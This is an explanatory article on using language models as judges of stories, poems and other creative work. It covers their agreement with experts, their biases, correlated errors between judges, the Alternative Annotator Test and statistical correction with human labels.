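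A magazine loses very little by waiting for that check, but a company with a release date has more to lose from a delay. OpenAI still committed to blocking future releases on the basis of qualitative signals, even when user trials look good. For a product with as many users as ChatGPT, finding out what the testers had noticed is worth a few days' delay.

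## Can language models serve as extra judges?

A magazine with one editor could use a language model as a second judge. The editor needs about 47 hours to read 500 stories. A language model can process them in far less time, doesn't get tired, and can repeat the work whenever a developer releases a new version. It is by far the cheapest second judge available to a team with one human expert, but its verdicts have their own weaknesses.

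### Setting up an LLM judge

The prompt for an LLM judge contains the text to judge, a question about it and the format for the answer. It can also include a rubric or examples that people have already scored. As with a human judge, researchers can ask for a score, a yes-or-no answer or a choice between two texts.

The wording of the prompt can change the result, so researchers often compare several versions. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well LLM judges predict readers' preferences between stories. In some prompts the researchers listed qualities such as imagery and tension, in one they simply asked for a comparison of quality, and in others they asked which story would get more upvotes on Reddit. For each family of models, they kept the prompt that did best on 500 practice pairs. They also showed every pair in both orders, because LLM judges can favour a text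 for its position.

LLM judges may avoid harsh scores when they score texts one at a time. In *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?*, Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues (2025) had models sort 90 poems into good, medium and bad, seeing one poem at a time. Thirty of the poems belonged in the bad group, but a 2023 version of GPT-4 put none there. The researchers then gave newer models 15 poems at once and asked for a ranked list, so that some poem had to come last.

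Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts. Haldar and Hockenmaier had three openly available models compare chatbot conversations three times with identical settings. Krippendorff's alpha across each model's runs was 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56. The most consistent model gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61% of the comparisons.

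On another task, spotting factual errors in summaries, taking the majority answer from three runs raised accuracy by one to three percentage points. Turning off the randomness lowered accuracy slightly below that of an average single run. A judge that always gives the same answer may therefore look reliable without being more accurate.

### Replacing, checking or extending the editor

If the magazine replaces its editor with an LLM judge, the judge's errors directly affect the result. This use requires the strongest evidence, because the judge has to be about as good as the editor.

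The editor could instead use the LLM judge for a second opinion. When they disagree about a story, she rereads it and makes the final decision. The disagreement doesn't show which of them is wrong, but it can draw her attention to a detail she missed. She should record her own verdict before seeing the LLM judge's, which may otherwise influence hers.

The LLM judge could also extend her work. She might judge 100 of 500 stories and have the LLM judge assess all 500, then use the 100 they both judged to measure and correct its errors. This can work even if the LLM judge is biased, as long as its verdicts correlate with hers strongly enough to be informative.

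### Accuracy on stories and poems

The first LLM judges to apply the TTCW agreed with experts no more than would be expected by chance. In 2023 the rubric's developers had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 answer its 14 questions about the same 48 stories that the experts had read. The models' average kappas with the experts' majority verdicts were 0.02, 0.04 and −0.01. The experts had passed the New Yorker stories on most tests and failed the models' stories on most, so an LLM judge that merely recognised professional fiction would have done much better. The three models were also judging their own work, since together they had written three-quarters of the stories.

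The results for poems were more encouraging. Sawicki and colleagues tested Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, on 90 poems in three tiers: 30 from the magazine *Poetry*, 30 from magazines that pay $5 to $10 a poem, and 30 from a website's section for beginners. In a 2015 study of the same poems, lay readers had tended to rate the beginners' poems highest. The rank correlation between the readers' quality ratings and the tiers was −0.33, and their highest correlation on any criterion was 0.38, for novelty. Claude ranked the poems for quality in sets of 15, and its averaged rankings had a correlation of 0.87 with the tiers, which means that it placed at least 74 of the 90 poems in the right tier.

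The method resembles the Consensual Assessment Technique, but it uses repeated queries to one model instead of independent experts. Agreement between those queries shows only that the model is consistent with itself. The model may also have seen some of the published poems during training. Outperforming lay readers is weak evidence of the model's ability here, since random guessing would also have done better than their quality ratings.

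*LitBench*, published at the EACL computational linguistics conference in March 2026, is a larger test. It contains 2,480 pairs of stories that people posted on Reddit in response to the same prompt. The story with more upvotes counts as the better one. Older stories have longer to collect votes, so Fein and colleagues used only pairs in which the more popular story was the newer one. They also balanced the pairs by length, because longer stories had tended to get more upvotes.

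| Judge | Agreement with readers' votes |
|---|---|
| Best models trained on 43,827 other pairs | 78% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. These judges are older than the best models of late 2026, which may do better. When the researchers trained models to write out their reasoning before choosing, accuracy fell to 72%, so a plausible explanation from an LLM judge gives little reason to trust its choice.

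Fein and colleagues acknowledge that upvotes also reflect humour, timing and an author's reputation. The trained judges had an advantage because they had learned the habits of Reddit voters, and they did not judge other material as well. On five other collections of paired texts, many of them AI-written, the best of them was right 47% to 67% of the time, and was close to chance on four of the five collections. One of those four came from the TTCW study, where it chose correctly in 68 of 144 pairs.

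The researchers also used the trained judge to pick the best and worst of 64 AI-written stories for each of 40 prompts. Online readers preferred the story it rated best in 56% of comparisons. That is a small advantage for the best story over the worst, and it suggests caution about using the judge to compare two similar models.

More recent models have had some success judging research ideas. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), GPT-5.1 and human annotators agreed on which research proposal was more original in 43 of 60 cases (72%). With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 59% to 82%. The paper presents this as support for using the model in place of human judges, but two annotators are a narrow basis for that.

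Accuracy also depends on which pairs researchers include. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) uses 263 pairs of creative texts by language models, including poetry, scripts and humour. Eleven professional evaluators spent eight hours learning the rubric and then scored the texts. A pair qualified only if at least two of its three evaluators preferred the same text and the scores were at least a point apart. These rules make the reference answers more trustworthy, but they exclude the close or disputed cases where an editor would most want a second opinion. An LLM judge will probably be more accurate on such a benchmark than on stories in general.

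### A preference for AI writing

An LLM judge may favour texts because they resemble its own. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* compared human and LLM ratings of stories by people and by models. The LLM judge strongly favoured the AI stories and gave every one of them a perfect score on several qualities, including originality and overall creativity. It rated the stories blind, so its preference must have come from the texts themselves. A judge that gives two models full marks can't help an editor decide which one writes better.

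The study calls this self-preference, but a judge that prefers AI stories to human ones may just like AI writing in general. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-examined an earlier study of whether models favour AI-written texts. It found that models share a taste for such texts, with no detectable extra preference for a judge's own output.

In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges also showed little favouritism towards their own model families. The study measured how much more often a judge preferred its own family's feedback than the other judges did. The difference was 3.8 percentage points for Gemma, 2.6 for Llama and −2.8 for Qwen, which chose its own family's feedback less often than the others did. This measure can't detect a preference that all the judges share, because it only compares LLM judges with each other.

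Language models may prefer AI writing because of the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, which also makes its writing more predictable. If the same training made judges favour predictable prose, they would reward the blandness that human editors complain about. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) followed models through their training and found that this hardly happened. When asked which story was more creative, no trained judge favoured the more predictable one more than its untrained version did. But on the same question, every trained judge failed a basic competence check that both untrained models passed. The word "creative" may therefore be a poor choice for a judge's prompt, even if the judge isn't biased towards predictability.

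Formatting can also influence LLM judges. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five LLM judges chose the version of an answer with markdown formatting, such as headings and bold type, 17 to 40 percentage points more often than human readers did. The fifth, GPT-4o, chose it about as often as the human readers. The comparison used only 30 pairs. The magazine can avoid this problem by converting all stories to plain text before judging.

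Whether a preference for AI writing counts as a bias depends on whose judgement the LLM judge is meant to predict. Lay readers in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experiment also preferred AI passages, even when experts preferred the human ones. An LLM judge with the same preference might predict what a magazine's subscribers like quite well, but predict its editor's choices badly.

### Ten judges, three and a half votes

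Even if ten LLM judges all prefer model A's story, they may all be making the same mistake. Copies of one model have the same training, and different companies train their models on overlapping data with similar methods.

Researchers express the loss as an effective number of judges. If n judges are equally accurate and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, their average is as precise as that of this many independent judges:

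effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) ρ)

Ten judges count as ten if their errors are independent (ρ = 0), but as only one if they always make the same errors (ρ = 1). As the number of judges, n, grows, the equivalent number of independent judges approaches 1 / ρ, so a correlation of 0.36 limits even an enormous panel to the equivalent of 2.8 judges.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 between nine LLM judges, making them equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, whereas nine independent judges with the same accuracy would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, even when they were unanimous.

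Using judges from different model families reduces shared errors somewhat. Among the 21 judging set-ups in *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, errors correlated at 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. The correlation across families is still substantial, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that varying the family, prompt or training did not eliminate shared errors.

These studies used tasks with reference answers, which let the researchers identify errors. Calculating the same correlation for a set of stories would require deciding which verdicts are right. LLM judges share a taste for AI writing, so there is little reason to assume they are more independent about fiction than about product labels. Human panels share prejudices too, so one extra human reader from a different background may add more information than several extra models.

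### The Alternative Annotator Test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a way to decide whether an LLM judge can replace a human one. The test removes one human at a time and compares how well that person and the LLM each match the remaining humans.

Suppose the editor, two colleagues and the LLM judge each decide whether 100 stories are publishable. The test first removes the editor and compares her decisions and the LLM judge's with those of the two colleagues. The editor and the LLM judge match the colleagues equally well on 65 stories. The editor matches them better on 20, and the LLM judge on 15. Counting ties for both, the editor does at least as well on 85% of the stories, and the LLM judge on 80%.

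The LLM judge is slightly worse, but it is also much cheaper, so the test gives it an allowance, ε. It wins against the editor if

LLM judge's share > human's share − ε

by a statistically significant margin. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled non-experts and 0.1 for online workers. With 0.2, the LLM judge's 80% only has to beat 65%, and it does so convincingly (p is about 0.006). With 0.1, it has to beat 75%, and the evidence is too weak (p is about 0.2). The procedure then removes each colleague in turn, with a correction for running several tests. The LLM judge passes if it wins against at least half of the humans.

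An LLM judge can therefore pass without being as good as an expert. The allowance is largest for experts because their time is expensive. This makes economic sense, but it can hide a real loss of quality, so researchers should report the allowance with the result.

### Why the test needs several humans

If the editor is the only human judge, removing her leaves nobody to compare the LLM judge with. With two humans, the test only shows whether the LLM judge or one person agrees more closely with the other person, and an eccentric reader could decide the outcome. Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three people and say that 50 to 100 texts are usually enough.

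They also offer a version for teams with one irreplaceable expert. The team recruits some non-experts and tests whether the LLM judge predicts the expert's verdicts better than the non-experts do. This is useful if the magazine has already decided to trust its editor, but it can't show whether that trust is justified, because her verdicts count as correct by definition. If she dislikes present-tense narration, an LLM judge that marks it down will score better.

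In *CreativityPrism*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the test to choose LLM judges for a set of creativity tasks. They kept a measure only if human judges agreed with one another with a kappa of at least 0.4 and the LLM judge passed. Five of the 14 TTCW tests remained, with the open model Qwen2.5-72B as judge. They cover the ending, the range of perspectives and the three kinds of originality. The test of subtext is not among them, even though experts had agreed on it with a kappa of 0.66, presumably because the LLM judge failed there.

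This is a clear improvement on the near-zero results of 2023, but the five tests were selected because the LLM judge succeeded on them, and the stories were still a mixture of New Yorker fiction and the output of weak 2023 models. For some of the other tasks, Hou and colleagues tried different judges until one passed, which raises the chance that it passed by luck. They acknowledge that their samples were small and that the annotators they recruited were computer scientists rather than experts in creativity.

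The original test works best when the same people judge all the texts. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this condition. It repeatedly draws random samples of texts and three human verdicts on each, replaces one of the three with the LLM judge's, and measures how disagreement changes. The LLM judge passes if disagreement rises by no more than about 10%.

Across 20 datasets and 18 models, LLM judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or in 95 when each used its best prompting method. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets. On some tasks, including one on persuasion, every model failed. None of the datasets consisted of stories or poems, so we can't infer from these results how often LLM judges would pass on fiction.

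Omar and colleagues recommend their test only when agreement between humans is at least 0.2, because below about 0.1 even an LLM judge that answers at random can pass. When human judges barely agree, there is little shared opinion for an LLM judge to match. Agreement on some creative judgements falls below 0.2, such as the comedians' 0.19 for the originality of jokes.

### Judges fitted to one expert

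When experts disagree, researchers can train or instruct an LLM judge to imitate one of them instead of a consensus. Hirota and colleagues tried this with about 300 AI-generated product ideas and more than 3,000 scores from business and technical experts. These experts' agreement on exact scores was often close to zero.

The study compared three kinds of LLM judge. One received only the rubric. An aggregate judge also received up to nine examples scored by other experts, and a personalised judge received the same number scored by the expert whose rating it had to predict. For one idea about customising medical records software, the expert gave 2 out of 5 for innovativeness. The personalised judge also gave 2, but the aggregate judge gave 4, although the two judges described the idea in similar terms.

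Personalised LLM judges usually agreed more with their expert. With GPT-5 mini, personalisation raised Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, from 0.19 to 0.40 for whether customers need the product and from 0.05 to 0.26 for the size of its market, though even the higher figures are modest.

Innovativeness, the quality closest to creativity, was an exception. With GPT-5 mini, the two kinds of judge did about equally well (0.23 and 0.24). With the study's other models, the aggregate judge picked out 68% of the ideas in an expert's top half, while the personalised judge picked out 56%. The experts agreed more about innovativeness than about most other qualities, so examples from colleagues may have been nearly as informative as the expert's own.

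For the magazine, a personalised judge could apply the editor's standards to stories she has no time to read. But it would not provide a second opinion, because the better it imitates her, the less evidence their agreement provides about the stories.

### Correcting an LLM judge with human labels

In a sound hybrid design, humans judge a random subset of the texts, the LLM judge assesses everything, and the researchers use its errors on the subset to correct the overall result. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the estimate in a form that amounts to:

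corrected average = LLM judge's average on the other texts − its average error on the human-judged texts

The error is the LLM judge's verdict minus the human's. If the subset is random, the correction removes the LLM judge's bias on average, whatever its cause.

Suppose model B has written 500 stories and the magazine wants to know how many have an ending that works. The editor reads 100 of them, chosen at random, and decides that 55 of them do. The editor's judgments alone give an estimate of 55%, with a standard error of 5.0 percentage points. The table shows what two imaginary LLM judges would add.

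| | Weak LLM judge | Good LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Says yes to, of the editor's 100 stories | 78 | 63 |
| Agrees with the editor on | 69 | 90 |
| Says yes to, of the other 400 stories | 80% | 65% |
| Average error | 23 points | 8 points |
| Corrected estimate | 57% | 57% |
| Standard error | 5.5 points | 3.9 points |

Without the correction, the weak judge would have overstated the success rate by more than 20 points. The correction fixes this, but the resulting estimate is less precise than one from the editor's 100 verdicts alone, because the judge's errors vary so much from story to story. With the good judge, the corrected estimate is as precise as if the editor had read about 165 stories, which saves her roughly six hours of reading. That gain is worthwhile, but far smaller than one might expect from 400 extra verdicts.

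A refinement gives the LLM judge's verdicts a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how well they predict the human ones. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) explains that with enough data, this version is never less powerful than using the human verdicts alone. It can do worse with very few human verdicts, so the paper's software requires at least 15 to run the calculation. Comparing two good models will usually require many more.

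The editor must choose the subset of stories at random. The LLM judge's errors are probably larger on stories it rated with low confidence, so the correction will be wrong if she reads only those. She also needs a separate subset for each model under comparison. Suppose the LLM judge passes 25 percentage points too many of B's stories and 10 too many of A's. A single correction for both would leave B with an undeserved advantage of 15 points. A new version of either model needs fresh human verdicts, because the LLM judge may respond differently to the new version's style.

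If the editor supplies all the human verdicts, the corrected result estimates what she would have said about all 500 stories. The correction removes the LLM judge's bias relative to her, but the result still reflects her own taste. Two other editors could read the same 100 stories in a little over nine hours each. The magazine could then correct the LLM judge towards the average of all three editors and see how much the editors disagree.
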